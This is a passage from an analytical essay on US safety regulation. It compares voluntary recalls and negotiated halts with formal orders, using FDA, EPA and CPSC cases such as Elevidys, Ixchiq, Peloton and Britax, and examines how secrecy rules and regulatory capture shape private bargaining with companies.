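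Old FDA files might offer a quicker way to test whether the power to order recalls affects voluntary ones. Congress gave the agency that power over infant formula in 1980, but over other food only in 2011. In the years between, the FDA requested both kinds of recall but could order only recalls of formula. If formula makers answered requests faster than other food companies before 2011, and the gap narrowed afterwards, that would be fairly strong evidence that the power matters. Formula makers are also few and have unusually anxious customers, but that was true both before and after 2011, so it would not readily explain a narrower gap.

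The Dacthal order of August 2024 allows another test. If it made the threat of an emergency suspension more believable, other companies with risky pesticides should now be offering the EPA more, and sooner, than before. The EPA could check this by comparing how long manufacturers took to answer its findings in the years before and after the order. It would have to separate the products it could plausibly suspend in an emergency from those it could not, because a change in the agency's leadership or workload would affect both groups.

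## Whether negotiated measures are as fast and complete as ordered ones

*The Food and Drug Administration's Food-Recall Process* (2017), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services, examined 30 of the 1,557 food recalls that companies reported between October 2012 and May 2015. The auditors searched the files for the date the FDA learned that a food might be dangerous and the date the company began to recall it. The average gap was 57 days, and the median was 29.

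All 30 recalls were voluntary, and 23 were in the FDA's most serious class. A smoked salmon seller recalled its product four days after the FDA reported finding *Listeria*, and two other companies began their recalls before the FDA knew of any problem. At the other extreme, the supplement maker Nutrex Research took 303 days. It disputed the FDA's view that the ingredient DMAA made its products unlawful, and it gave away free samples for more than eight months after a warning letter. Six recalls took more than 100 days each and together account for almost 60 percent of the total delay.

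The FDA replied that the 30 cases were "extreme outliers," some of which involved criminal conduct. By its figures, companies started a recall on average less than four days after the agency learned of a problem, and less than three days after in the most dangerous cases.

Both sets of figures could be right. If all 1,557 recalls took an average of four days, they took 6,228 days in total. The 30 audited recalls took 1,712 of those days, so the other 1,527 would have averaged about three days each. A few companies can resist for months without changing the overall average much.

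But the FDA's four-day average rests on poor data. Its recall database had no field for the date the agency learned of a danger, and it had the wrong start date for 11 of the 30 recalls the auditors checked. According to the database, a third of the 30 began within two days, but the auditors found from the files that only five had. They did not check the other recalls, so nobody knows how far off the average is.

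### Would an order have been quicker?

On paper, an order should be faster than a voluntary recall because the mandatory process should take only about six days, but staff can't begin it until agency scientists have finished a health hazard evaluation, a written judgment of how dangerous the food is. In 12 of the audited recalls, the scientists finished a new evaluation only after the company had started its recall. They finished a median of 111 days after the FDA learned of the danger, so an order at that pace would have come later than the voluntary recall.

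This comparison is slightly biased against orders, because the scientists had less reason to hurry once a company had agreed to act. Still, some of the causes the auditors found would also slow an order. Companies were slow to hand over information. Staff disagreed about how much evidence the law required, and some thought it had to be "water tight," although section 423 asks only for a reasonable probability of serious harm. NRC staff had set themselves a similarly high standard at Davis-Besse. FDA officials also told the auditors that they needed stronger evidence when a company was reluctant, which made it hardest to issue orders to the companies most likely to need them.

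For example, the FDA found *Salmonella* in samples from nSpired Natural Foods' plant on March 7, 2014, and by May 12 genetic sequencing had matched the bacteria to samples from sick people. The company did not agree to recall its nut butter until August 15, the day the FDA considered using its power to order a recall, and the recall began four days later. At least 14 people fell ill in the outbreak.

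Five months of discussion ended on the day an order became a possibility, which suggests that the power mattered. The audit doesn't establish whether officials mentioned the power to the company. If they did, they were partly bluffing, because the FDA could not have started the formal process in August. It didn't finish its hazard evaluation until almost two months after the recall began.

### Elevidys

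In July 2025 Sarepta Therapeutics stopped shipping its best-selling product, Elevidys, four days after the FDA asked it to. Elevidys is a one-time gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that affects boys and young men. Earlier that year, two teenage boys who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment, and in June Sarepta stopped shipping the therapy for patients who could not walk. Then a 51-year-old man died in a trial of another Sarepta therapy, which uses the same type of virus to carry genes into the body.

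On Friday, July 18, the FDA announced that it had asked Sarepta to stop all shipments and that the company had refused. The same day, the agency halted Sarepta's trials of related therapies and revoked a special designation for the technology behind them. Sarepta Therapeutics (2025) called the shipping request "informal" and said it would keep supplying patients who could still walk because the data showed no new danger to them.

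The refusal lasted three days. On Monday the FDA said it would use its "full regulatory authority" to enforce the request, according to Medical Brief. That evening Sarepta Therapeutics (2025) announced a pause from the close of business on Tuesday. Its chief executive, Doug Ingram, said that keeping a productive relationship with the FDA "required this temporary suspension," but did not say that the company had changed its mind about the science.

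Most commentary at the time assumed that the FDA's formal options were slow. Click2Houston's *Sarepta shares slide again as drugmaker bows to FDA pressure* (2025), an Associated Press story, said the agency usually makes informal requests because pulling a drug from the market can take months or even years. FDA commissioner Marty Makary had said the agency was considering revoking the approval, but analysts quoted in BioSpace's *Lack of Transparency Tarnishes Sarepta's Sheen as Patient Deaths Trigger FDA Battle* thought this "could take years."

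The FDA also had the faster power to suspend the license that Elevidys's maker needs to sell it. Elevidys is a biologic, a class of medicine that includes vaccines and gene therapies. FDA's *Enforcement Actions (CBER)* describes two ways to take away a biologic's license. Revocation normally starts with a notice and gives the company a chance to fix the problem. Suspension takes effect immediately, but it requires reasonable grounds to believe that a basis for revocation exists and endangers health.

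A suspension of Elevidys might not have survived in court. All three patients who died had lost the ability to walk, and Sarepta had already stopped supplying such patients. By the company's account, the FDA had known about the third death since July 3. The analysts in BioSpace suspected that the agency acted on July 18 because the press had reported the death the day before. A judge might have asked why a danger that officials had tolerated for two weeks had become an emergency.

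In the bargaining model's terms, *q* may have been fairly low, but Sarepta gave in anyway. It had other therapies that needed the FDA's approval, and the agency had just shown what it could do to them. Noah would call this arm-twisting. One analyst told investors that defiance would have "irreparably damaged" relations with the agency. Public pressure was also building, and Children's Hospital Los Angeles had stopped giving the treatment after the FDA's announcement, before Sarepta agreed to anything.

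The request worked four days after the FDA made it. That was 19 days after the agency first learned of a danger, the starting point the HHS auditors used.

On July 28, six days after the pause on shipments for patients who could walk began, the FDA recommended lifting it. One analyst had expected it to last three to six months. The agency had investigated the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil and concluded that Elevidys had not caused it, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025). Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* noted that the agency did not address the three deaths that had led to the pause.

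In November the FDA made the narrower restriction permanent (FDA, 2025). It limited the license to patients who can walk, added its most prominent type of warning, and required Sarepta to follow 200 patients for at least a year. Elevidys is thus licensed for the same group that Sarepta wanted to keep supplying in July. A complete halt is sometimes the wrong measure, and a company that offers a partial one is sometimes right about the science. Ingram said that people with Duchenne lose muscle daily, so even a short halt does harm. This pause did much less harm than a six-month halt would have, because the FDA could end it with just a recommendation.

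### Ixchiq

Five weeks after the Elevidys request, the FDA used its suspension power against Ixchiq, a travel vaccine made by the French company Valneva. Ixchiq contains a weakened live virus and protects against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain. Vinay Prasad, the head of the FDA's biologics center, signed the order. He had also spoken for the agency on Elevidys.

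The dispute began with a softer measure on May 9, 2025, when the FDA recommended that people aged 60 and over stop receiving the vaccine while officials investigated serious reactions, according to CIDRAP's *FDA suspends license for chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq over serious safety concerns*. The agency lifted this pause on August 6 and approved new safety wording for the label. On August 15 it learned of four more serious reactions. One was in a 55-year-old man, too young for the earlier pause to cover, who may have had meningitis or another brain disorder.

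A week later an official told Valneva by telephone that its license was suspended. The suspension took effect at 1:35 p.m. on August 22, according to the letter confirming the call (FDA, 2025). In the letter, Prasad cited 32 reports of serious reactions, including 21 hospitalizations and three deaths. He concluded that the vaccine appeared to be causing an illness like the one it was supposed to prevent. Tests had found the vaccine strain of the virus in one person who died and in four other reported cases.

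The order stopped shipments immediately but did not settle the dispute. Under the regulation published by FindLaw, the FDA must follow a suspension by either moving to revoke the license or, if the company agrees, putting revocation on hold while the two sides resolve the matter. Prasad's letter gave Valneva ten working days to ask for a delay in the formal withdrawal. Even an emergency order therefore leads back to negotiation, but the product stays off the market in the meantime.

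Nearly five months later, Valneva (2026) was still waiting for further information about its formal response to the suspension. The FDA then also put the company's permission to run US trials on hold, pending an investigation of another serious reaction abroad. In January 2026 Valneva gave up the license application and the trial permission. It called the withdrawal voluntary and still considers that the vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks.

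The two routes also gave the FDA different chances to learn more. Elevidys stayed on the market, so the agency could require a study of 200 patients. Valneva still intends to run the follow-up studies it had planned for Ixchiq, subject to talks with regulators, but it no longer has a US license that depends on the results.

The evidence of harm differed between these two cases, so they don't establish that requests end in sensible compromises and orders end in deadlock. Laboratory tests tied the vaccine strain to particular patients, whereas the deaths after gene therapy were weak evidence of the risk to patients who could still walk. The FDA may also have been more reluctant to suspend the only approved gene therapy for a fatal disease than a vaccine for travelers, who can postpone a trip.

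### The last few days and the months before

In several of the cases described so far, the halt came within a week of the agency taking a decisive step, whether or not that step was an order.

| Product | Agency's last step before the halt | Time from that step to the halt | Time since an earlier warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasel pet treats | Formal letter under section 423(a) | 6 days | About five months since the FDA learned of the *Salmonella* |
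| OxyElite Pro supplement | Formal letter under section 423(a) | 3 days | 46 days since the FDA learned of the danger |
| nSpired nut butter | Considering a mandatory recall | 4 days | 165 days since the FDA found *Salmonella* |
| Elevidys, for patients who can walk | Public request, with trials halted the same day | 4 days | 19 days since Sarepta reported the third death |
| Ixchiq vaccine | License suspension | Immediate | 105 days since the FDA recommended a pause for older people |
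| Dacthal pesticide | Emergency suspension | Immediate | About two years since the EPA received the thyroid study |

An order saves perhaps three to six days at the end of the process. Those days can matter when people are eating contaminated food, but in most of these cases far more time passed before the agency was ready to insist on action. Officials were testing samples, waiting for company data, trying partial measures, or deciding whether they had enough evidence. Some of that time was well spent, because an agency that halted every product at the first bad report would stop many safe ones.

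The table makes negotiation look faster than it is, because it lists only the last step. The maker of Dacthal kept selling it for more than four months after the EPA threatened an emergency suspension, and Raw Farm resisted a recall for at least 18 days. Negotiation can be about as quick as an order if the company expects serious consequences within days, but otherwise it can last as long as the company finds delay worthwhile.

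### Partial recalls and poor follow-through

A company can also start a recall promptly but leave much of the dangerous product on sale. In July 2014, Virginia officials told the FDA that they had found *Listeria* in cheese from Oasis Brands, a Florida company. Within three days, Oasis recalled the cheese with one expiration date. FDA inspectors then found the bacteria in the plant, and the owner agreed to temporarily suspend production and distribution.

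The owner broke that agreement. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the company shipped 3,332 packages of possibly contaminated cheese in late September, although the owner knew of a positive test. Oasis did not recall everything until October 17, which was 81 days after the FDA first heard of the problem. At least nine people fell ill, and one of them, an infant, died.

An order would have covered the whole product from the start and given FDA staff clear authority to act on the first violation. It might not have stopped this owner, who was already risking prison by selling contaminated food and later received a 15-month sentence. But the FDA had accepted a promise from a company whose plant it knew was contaminated, and asked about the company's plans by letter while the cheese stayed in storage, ready to ship.

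After a recall begins, FDA staff are supposed to contact a sample of the shops and distributors that received the product, to check that they know about the recall and have acted on it. The agency's procedures allow about 20 days for this. The auditors found that staff made these checks in 25 of the recalls and finished late in 21 of them, with a median of 69 days for the late ones.

Reaction Nutrition started recalling a supplement with an undeclared allergen within three days, but the recall was incomplete. About ten months later, FDA staff found the mislabeled product still on sale in three stores. They did not complete their last check until 547 days after the company sent its recall notice.

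The FDA has less control over a voluntary recall than an ordered one. It can ask the company for progress reports but can't require them, and seven companies in the audit ignored the request. Four others sent none because the FDA had not asked. Among the 19 companies that reported, the median wait for the first report was 122 days. By contrast, a recall order under section 423 sets a timetable and requires progress reports.

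A formal threat did not fix this weakness. USPlabs recalled OxyElite Pro three days after the FDA's section 423(a) letter, faster than most companies in the audit acted after the FDA learned of a danger. The product had gone to 1,598 U.S. businesses, and the FDA planned to check 160 of them but assigned only 16 checks. USPlabs sent its first progress report 212 days after the recall began. Once the company had agreed to the recall, the threat of an order was gone, and the FDA had little other means of demanding reports.

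An order would have made the reports compulsory, but it would not have given the FDA more staff to visit shops. An order is also not always broader than a voluntary measure. The Ixchiq letter barred new shipments and required Valneva to notify recent distributors and hand over delivery records, but it did not require the company to take back doses already delivered.

### Why simple averages mislead

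The average voluntary measure and the average ordered one are hard to compare fairly because agencies don't choose cases for orders at random. A company that agrees at once never receives an order, so the ordered group contains mostly companies that resisted.

This can badly distort the result. Suppose officials ask 100 companies to recall a product. Ninety agree and start three days later. The other ten spend 60 days disputing the request, until the agency issues orders that take effect six days later. The average is three days for voluntary recalls and 66 for ordered ones, so orders appear to take 22 times as long.

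Now suppose that Congress repeals the power, and the ten stubborn companies hold out for 150 days before giving in. Every recall is now voluntary, and the average for all 100 is

(90 × 3 + 10 × 150) / 100 = 17.7 days.

With the power in place, the average for all 100 was

(90 × 3 + 10 × 66) / 100 = 9.3 days.

The right comparison is the average delay across all the companies with and without the power. The power cut that delay almost in half, even though the orders themselves looked slow.

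The comparison can also be biased in favor of orders. Officials who fear losing in court will save orders for cases with unusually strong evidence, and those cases may move quickly because of that evidence. The FDA suspended Ixchiq only a week after the last batch of reports partly because it had been collecting evidence on the vaccine since at least May.

The HHS audit also has a selection problem. The auditors deliberately looked for troublesome recalls, using a slow start as one of the signs, and warned that their results did not apply to food recalls in general. The 57-day average and the four days for Elevidys therefore can't be compared as typical results of two different methods, especially since both were voluntary. The FDA issued no food recall orders during the audit period, so even the most resistant company in the audit counts as having acted voluntarily.

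The audit does support the narrower claim that companies that resist can delay a recall. The FDA had no deadline for staff to request a recall, or to move towards an order if the company stalled, and some companies took advantage of this. In 2016 the agency set up a team of senior officials to decide the hardest food cases. The auditors also recommended a deadline for starting the mandatory process, and the FDA's handbook now gives staff 24 hours. But the 24 hours begin only when staff conclude that the legal test is met. They have to finish a hazard evaluation first, which took 222 days in the nut butter case.

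## What the public learns, and whether private bargaining favours industry

The public learned how long some food companies had delayed recalls only because auditors reviewed the FDA's files. Shoppers learn from a recall notice what to throw away and why, but rarely that the agency had asked for the recall months earlier or what the company had offered instead. Critics of negotiation suspect that bargaining in private gets companies better terms than officials could defend in public.

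### What each instrument reveals

| Instrument | What the public usually sees | Can the public check compliance? | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Nothing, unless the company refuses and the agency says so | No | Petition the agency |
| Voluntary recall | The hazard and the remedy, but seldom the agency's request | Rarely | Complain to the agency |
| NRC confirmatory action letter | The safety concern and the promised steps | Partly, through inspection findings | Petition the NRC for stronger action |
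| Consent order | The charges and the terms | Partly, since progress reports usually go to the agency | Comment, under some agencies' rules |
| Emergency order | The order and the reasons for it | Partly, for the same reason | Sometimes sue, if the order harms them |

Requests mostly become public when they fail. The FDA announced its requests to Sarepta and Imperial Nougat after both companies had refused. If they had agreed at once, the public would have seen two voluntary measures and might never have known that the agency had asked for them.

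A confirmatory action letter reveals more, because it lists what the company has promised. The NRC published the one it sent to the owner of Davis-Besse in March 2002. But such a letter is not one of the agency's main sanctions, which an NRC manual lists as violation notices, civil penalties and orders. A neighbor who thinks the promised steps are too weak normally has no hearing to join, but can petition for stronger action. NRC guidance provides for public notices when the agency receives a petition and when it decides one.

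Some consent orders give outsiders a formal chance to object. In *Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2023), a penalty settlement with an exercise equipment company, CPSC published the charges, the company's response and the terms. Anyone could object in writing within 15 days, and if nobody did, the settlement would become final on the 16th day. Peloton must also send the agency a sworn report on its safety program every year for five years, but the settlement does not require anyone to publish those reports.

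Emergency orders are the most open to public scrutiny. The FDA set out the evidence of harm in its letter suspending Ixchiq, and the Energy Department's order to keep the Campbell coal plant running gave Michigan's attorney general something to challenge in court.

### When an agency decides not to act

Judges usually won't help outsiders who want a tougher measure. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs it had not approved for executions, and the agency refused. The U.S. Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, unless Congress has limited the agency's discretion and provided a standard for judging it.

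The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion* sets out some of the Court's reasons. When an agency acts against someone, a judge can at least ask whether it exceeded its powers. A refusal to act gives the judge less to examine and resembles a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges, which courts have long left to the executive branch.

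The presumption has protected the NRC. According to a brief by the Justice Department, an appeals court dismissed a challenge to the NRC's refusal to take enforcement action because neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the agency's own rules gave the court a standard to apply. The court also rejected a claim that the agency had abdicated its responsibilities. A court would probably also have dismissed a challenge to the November 2001 deal from someone living near Davis-Besse.

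Congress can make it easier for courts to review an agency's failure to act by requiring the agency to act. An outsider has a better argument under the tobacco law, which provides that the FDA "shall issue an order", than under section 423, which provides that it may. The outsider must still have standing, meaning a personal injury that a court can remedy. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025) describes how severely the Supreme Court has limited standing to challenge government inaction, though the Court has also suggested that an agency may not adopt a policy of abandoning enforcement altogether.

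These rules favour industry in bargaining even if every official is honest. A company can sue over an order it considers too harsh, but the people an agency is supposed to protect usually can't sue over a deal they consider too lenient. An official who wants to stay out of court therefore has a reason to settle on terms the company likes.

### Section 6(b)

The CPSC also works under a secrecy rule that other safety agencies don't have. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information*, covers information that would let the public readily identify a product's maker. Before releasing such information, the CPSC must normally send the company a summary and give it at least 15 days' notice and a chance to comment. The agency must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and its release is fair. If the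 company disputes a document's accuracy, the CPSC must give another five days' notice before releasing it, and the company can ask a federal court to block the release.

A stricter rule covers the reports that companies must by law promptly make to the CPSC about serious defects in their products. The agency generally can't publish such a report unless it has filed a complaint or accepted a settlement, the company consents, or the agency publishes a finding that public health and safety require disclosure. The rule is reasonable in that a company may report sooner if its report won't immediately become public, and a false alarm can do lasting damage.

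Most of the limits on disclosure end once the CPSC files a complaint, so secrecy mainly covers the private bargaining before then. This gives a company one more reason to settle before the CPSC files.

In 1980 the Supreme Court decided that section 6(b) also covers requests under the Freedom of Information Act (CPSC, *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act*, 2023). This creates a lot of paperwork, because if a requested document names 20 companies, staff send each one a copy with the other 19 names blacked out. Gregg's *Delay and Secrecy* (2019) reports that the CPSC sent companies 6,639 notices in 2014. The agency overruled a company's claim of inaccuracy 203 times, about 3 percent of the number of notices.

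Gregg, a lawyer at the consumer group Public Citizen, argues that section 6(b) gives companies a virtual veto. His main example is the Rock 'n Play, a sloping baby sleeper made by Fisher-Price. In May 2018 the CPSC warned parents about "inclined sleep products" without naming any, although it knew of infant deaths. Staff then accidentally released unredacted data to *Consumer Reports*, which learned from it that the agency knew of at least 19 deaths linked to the Rock 'n Play. The CPSC and Fisher-Price named the product the day before the magazine published its findings in April 2019. Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million sleepers four days after publication.

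But "veto" overstates the law, because the CPSC can publish over a company's objection. Companies lost all four of the lawsuits Gregg describes. In one, the judge found that the agency had violated section 6(b) but still refused to order a retraction.

Commissioners have disagreed about whether the statute prevents timely warnings. In *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric on Passage of the Supplemental Notice* (February 2023), Hoehn-Saric wrote that section 6(b) often does, because the agency has to negotiate with the manufacturer. He added that the CPSC's own rules had been stricter than the statute for almost 40 years. In *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman* (2023), Feldman answered that the agency can publish a warning within 24 hours if it finds that health and safety require it. He blamed the near absence of unilateral warnings from 2013 to 2016 on a lack of will.

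The later record mostly supports Feldman. The CPSC issued 38 warnings in 2023 and 63 in 2024 after companies refused a recall, according to *Safe at Home 2025* (Public Interest Network, 2025). Figures in *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025* (Mays, 2026) imply about 119 in 2025. Congress had not changed section 6(b), so the CPSC could probably have issued many more warnings in the earlier years. Still, a law that exposes an agency to lawsuits can keep cautious officials quiet even when they are free to speak, much as fear of losing in court restrained the NRC's staff.

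### Peloton

Peloton's 2021 dispute with the CPSC shows how a private negotiation can look to outsiders. The company's Tread+ treadmill could pull children, pets and objects under its rear. On March 3 Peloton learned that a six-year-old had died this way, and reported the death to the CPSC the next day. According to charges the CPSC later published, there had by then been more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects being pulled under the machine. Peloton settled without admitting the charges.

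The company's chief executive, John Foley, told owners about the death on March 18 and reminded them to follow the safety instructions. The CPSC announced an investigation the next day. Schakowsky (2021), who chaired the House subcommittee on consumer protection, complained that neither the company nor the agency gave consumers any further guidance for more than three weeks. She asked the CPSC whether section 6(b) had slowed it down.

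In private, the CPSC and Peloton were arguing. The CPSC had urged a recall, according to Consumer Reports' *Urgent Safety Warning Issued for Peloton Tread+ Treadmill*. Peloton (2021) said it had offered to make a joint announcement about the danger of ignoring the instructions. The company also withheld some families' personal details until it was subpoenaed, saying it did so to protect their privacy. Product Safety Letter's *Timing and Control of Safety Notices Is at Core of CPSC's Peloton* (2021) describes the central disagreement as whether the treadmill or its users were to blame.

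On April 17 the CPSC issued a unilateral warning, citing 39 incidents and telling people with small children or pets at home to stop using the treadmill (reprinted in *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Died and More than 70*, CPSC, 2021). Section 6(b) required the agency to include the company's comments, so the same release included Peloton's claims that the warning was "inaccurate and misleading" and that the treadmill was safe. The warning did not entitle owners to a refund or a repair (Fortune, 2021). Eighteen days after the warning, Peloton agreed to a recall with full refunds.

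Section 6(b) probably accounts for only part of the 44 days between Peloton's report and the warning. If the CPSC had been ready to publish on March 4, the two notice periods would have ended by March 24, and a health and safety finding could have shortened them. The agency also needed time to investigate, and Peloton had good reason to resist. It had sold about 125,000 treadmills for about $4,295 each, so full refunds for all of them would have cost about $537 million.

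The CPSC has to file a complaint and go through a hearing before it can order a recall, which can take years, so Peloton faced little threat of a quick order. The public warning seems to have put more pressure on Peloton, though Consumer Federation of America's *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmill After Child's Death and Over 70 Incidents* (2021) notes that the company had also refused calls for a recall from legislators and consumer groups. *Consumer Reports* dropped the treadmill from its ratings four days after the warning.

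Even the recall notice left a lot out. It listed 72 incident reports, less than half the number in the charges published 20 months later. The two documents may count incidents differently, since the later one lists fewer injuries, but owners had no way to ask about the gap in 2021. They also could not have known that Peloton had delivered 38 more treadmills after agreeing to recall them. Those deliveries cost the company $3.04 million of its $19.065 million penalty, or $80,000 per treadmill. The penalty talks were confidential and came to light in September 2022 because Peloton mentioned them in a filing for investors, according to Claims Journal's *Peloton Says CPSC Staff Recommends Civil Penalties Related to Treadmill Recall* (2022).

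### Do officials go easy on industry in private?

Secrecy would matter less if officials bargained as hard in private as they do in public. Critics who doubt that they do often point to the "revolving door" of staff moving between agencies and the companies they regulate.

Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, tested this idea on Australian nursing home inspectors. They found that capture was three distinct attitudes: identifying with the industry, sympathizing with the trouble homes had in meeting the standards, and not being very tough. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. The other two attitudes were linked to hoping for a job in the industry, but not to having held one.

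However, neither these attitudes nor the inspectors' careers explained much about how tough the inspectors were in practice. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends on the situation, and they opposed restrictions on moving between the industry and the agency. They also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave, which could gradually make an agency more lenient even if nobody's views changed.

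The study is a useful check on the assumption that an official's work history predicts leniency. But it covers one kind of inspector in one country more than 30 years ago, and a nursing home inspector has much less at stake than an official negotiating a $537 million recall. *Chicago Booth Review* describes how critics of the revolving door long relied on anecdotes before researchers began to test their claims with data. Such claims are hard to test partly because the influence may leave no trace. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe requires an agreement, whereas an official who hopes for a job only has to notice how companies treated earlier officials. Their argument is theoretical, and it implies that capture is hard to prove or disprove.

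### Britax

The CPSC's case against Britax, which made BOB jogging strollers, is probably the agency's best-known example of alleged favoritism. The front wheel of some strollers could come off while a parent was running. By February 2018, the CPSC had received about 200 reports of this, which described at least 50 injuries to children and 47 to adults.

The Washington Post's *How the GOP-led Consumer Product Safety Commission squelched a stroller recall* (2019) reconstructed the private part of the case from documents and interviews with eight current and former senior officials. In March 2017 staff made a preliminary finding that the wheel was a substantial hazard. They spent months asking Britax to recall nearly 500,000 strollers, but the company refused, saying the strollers met safety standards and were safe when used as instructed. According to the officials, Ann Marie Buerkle, the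 Republican acting chairwoman, would not let staff put more pressure on the company. The Democratic commissioners, who then held a majority, did not know about the investigation until one heard of it informally late that year. Buerkle disputed both claims.

The Democrats demanded a briefing, and in February 2018 the commission voted three to one to sue. Republican appointees then began to fill the empty seats. A two-to-two vote stopped the agency's lawyers from questioning three former BOB employees under subpoena. On November 9 the commission voted three to two to accept a settlement (CPSC, *Record of Commission Action*, 2018).

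Britax agreed to run an information campaign on how to use the wheel's quick-release lever. Owners of strollers made between 2009 and September 2015 could ask for a free replacement part or a 20 percent discount on a new stroller. Owners of older strollers could get only the discount. The agreement stated that none of this was a recall, and BOB Gear (2018) announced that it had resolved the lawsuit "without a recall or corrective action plan."

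In *Dissenting Opinion of Commissioners Adler and Kaye*, Adler and Kaye (2018), the Democrats who voted against the settlement, called the company's planned notice to retailers "aggressively misleading" because it mentioned incentives but did not clearly tell people they could get a repair. They also objected that the repair offer left out about two-thirds of the years in which the strollers were made and would expire after 12 months. By the end of March 2019, the campaign's instructional video had 195 views on YouTube.

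Buerkle (2019) gave a different account in *Statement from CPSC Acting Chairman Ann Marie Buerkle On Britax Settlement*, writing that career staff had negotiated and recommended the settlement, and that it helped consumers much sooner than a long and uncertain lawsuit would have. Feldman, who had joined the commission two months before the vote, told the newspaper he doubted that a trial would have achieved anything nearly as strong. BOB Gear (2019) objected to the suggestion that the outcome was simply politics.

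Staff recommended the deal after losing three witnesses because of the tied vote, so their recommendation is weak evidence that the case was weak from the start. Britax had an argument, since the stroller had passed the required wheel test, but the agency's lawyer replied that the test did not reproduce real use.

Under the strict definition of capture, critics would have to show that the industry deliberately and repeatedly turned policy in its favour. Britax's spending on a lobbyist in 2018 was legal and small, at $40,000. The decisive change was in the commission's majority, which resulted from a presidential election. Industry lawyers Millar and Green called the approach "welcome news for businesses" in *CPSC Is Shifting Toward Voluntary Standards*. The CPSC also fined fewer companies, down from 12 in 2015–2016 to five in 2017–2018. The drop is consistent with capture, but also with voters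 getting the lighter regulation they had chosen.

Feldman voted for the Britax settlement, but as acting chairman he oversaw the record number of unilateral warnings in 2025. An official captured by industry in 2018 would have been unlikely to do that.

### A seat for outsiders

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a remedy for capture that keeps negotiation. A public-interest group would get all the information the regulator has, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and have the same right to sue. An industry would then have to win over both the regulator and the group. Because the group could also be captured, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place.

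American product safety law provides only parts of this. Section 6(b) limits the CPSC's freedom to share a company's information with a consumer group, although congressional committees can demand it, as Schakowsky did over Peloton. Outsiders can comment on a penalty settlement, but usually only after the parties have agreed the terms. In the Peloton case, that was 20 months after the recall.

Groups therefore tend to get involved late. According to headlines collected by Product Safety Letter (2026), Parents Against Tipovers has been raising concerns with CPSC staff about a dresser recall from September 2026, including a possible four-month wait for the remedy. Had the group been part of the negotiations, it could have objected before the recall began. The public could watch the CPSC's November 18 online meeting on its priorities but could not take part. The Consumer Federation of America,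 which supported loosening the secrecy rules in *CFA Submits Comments to U.S. CPSC on Section 6(b)* (2023), was still urging the agency in August 2026 to engage with the public more openly.

Local law allows lawsuits in some places. In 2026, a new organization, the Consumer Advocacy Institute, filed more than 120 lawsuits in about seven weeks under Washington, D.C., law, most of them alleging violations of CPSC requirements. Lawsuits on that scale could catch companies that the agency overlooks, or they could mostly produce settlements for the people who bring them. None of these arrangements combines all the powers Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind, so none is a real test of their proposal.

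Giving an advocate a seat in the talks also creates practical problems. Companies may share less with an advocate present, and a third party can slow down talks about an urgent danger. It is unclear who should have the seat. In the Elevidys case, a group of families who wanted the treatment and a group worried about its safety could both have claimed to represent patients.

### Favors and punishments

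Private bargaining could also let officials reward or punish a company for political reasons. A company that fails to stop a formal order can ask a judge to examine the officials' motives, but after *Heckler v. Chaney* the public has little chance of challenging officials' decision not to act against a company they favor.

In a list of its achievements, the CPSC (2026) wrote that it had dismissed employees for misconduct that included "the targeting of businesses for political reasons." It did not name the businesses or describe what the employees had done, so outsiders can't tell whether the agency removed biased employees or dismissed them for political reasons of its own.

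The commission has also lost its internal opposition. President Trump fired its three Democratic members in 2025. A judge reinstated them in June, but the Supreme Court put that ruling on hold in July. From August, Feldman alone held nearly all of the commission's authority, under a delegation that no court had ruled on when Mondaq described it. Two more Republicans joined in August and September 2026. Hoehn-Saric, one of the fired commissioners, argued in March that an independent commission guards against improper influence.

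He has a stake in the question, but the Britax case supports him on one point. Commissioners from the other party discovered that an investigation had stalled, forced a vote on it, and later published a detailed criticism of the settlement. A one-party commission may have nobody who wants to do this.

In August 2026 the National Association of Manufacturers told the CPSC that it should have a procedure for deciding when a hazard justifies a unilateral warning. A clear procedure would make it harder for officials to warn the public about one company and spare another, but it could also delay warnings about real dangers if it required many steps.

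### How much of the harm comes from secrecy

While talks continue, secrecy can harm people who own a dangerous product. Parents could not know to avoid the Rock 'n Play from a warning that didn't name it. This harm doesn't depend on who gets the better deal, and an agency can often prevent it by warning the public while it negotiates.

The effect of secrecy on the deal itself is harder to predict. In the earlier bargaining example, a full pause costs the company $40 million, an ordered pause costs $200 million, and *q* is the chance that refusing leads to an order that stands. Now let *L* be what the company loses if the public learns that it refused, and *D* what it loses if the public learns that it agreed, both in millions of dollars. The company agrees to a full pause if

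40 + *D* ≤ 200*q* + *L*.

With *q* at 0.1, publicity produces a full pause only if *L* exceeds *D* by at least $20 million. Customers who are angry about a refusal make *L* larger. But customers frightened by the danger itself may leave whether or not the company pauses, in which case *L* and *D* are about equal and publicity doesn't change the company's decision. An agency that announces every concession but keeps refusals quiet makes agreement less likely.

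Peloton probably had a large *L* because it was a famous brand that sold expensive machines to families, but many other companies do not. By Public Interest Network's count, about 22 percent of the roughly 541 recalls and warnings in 2025 were warnings about companies that had not agreed to a recall, up from 17 percent in 2024. Some of these companies were probably obscure online sellers with little reputation to lose.

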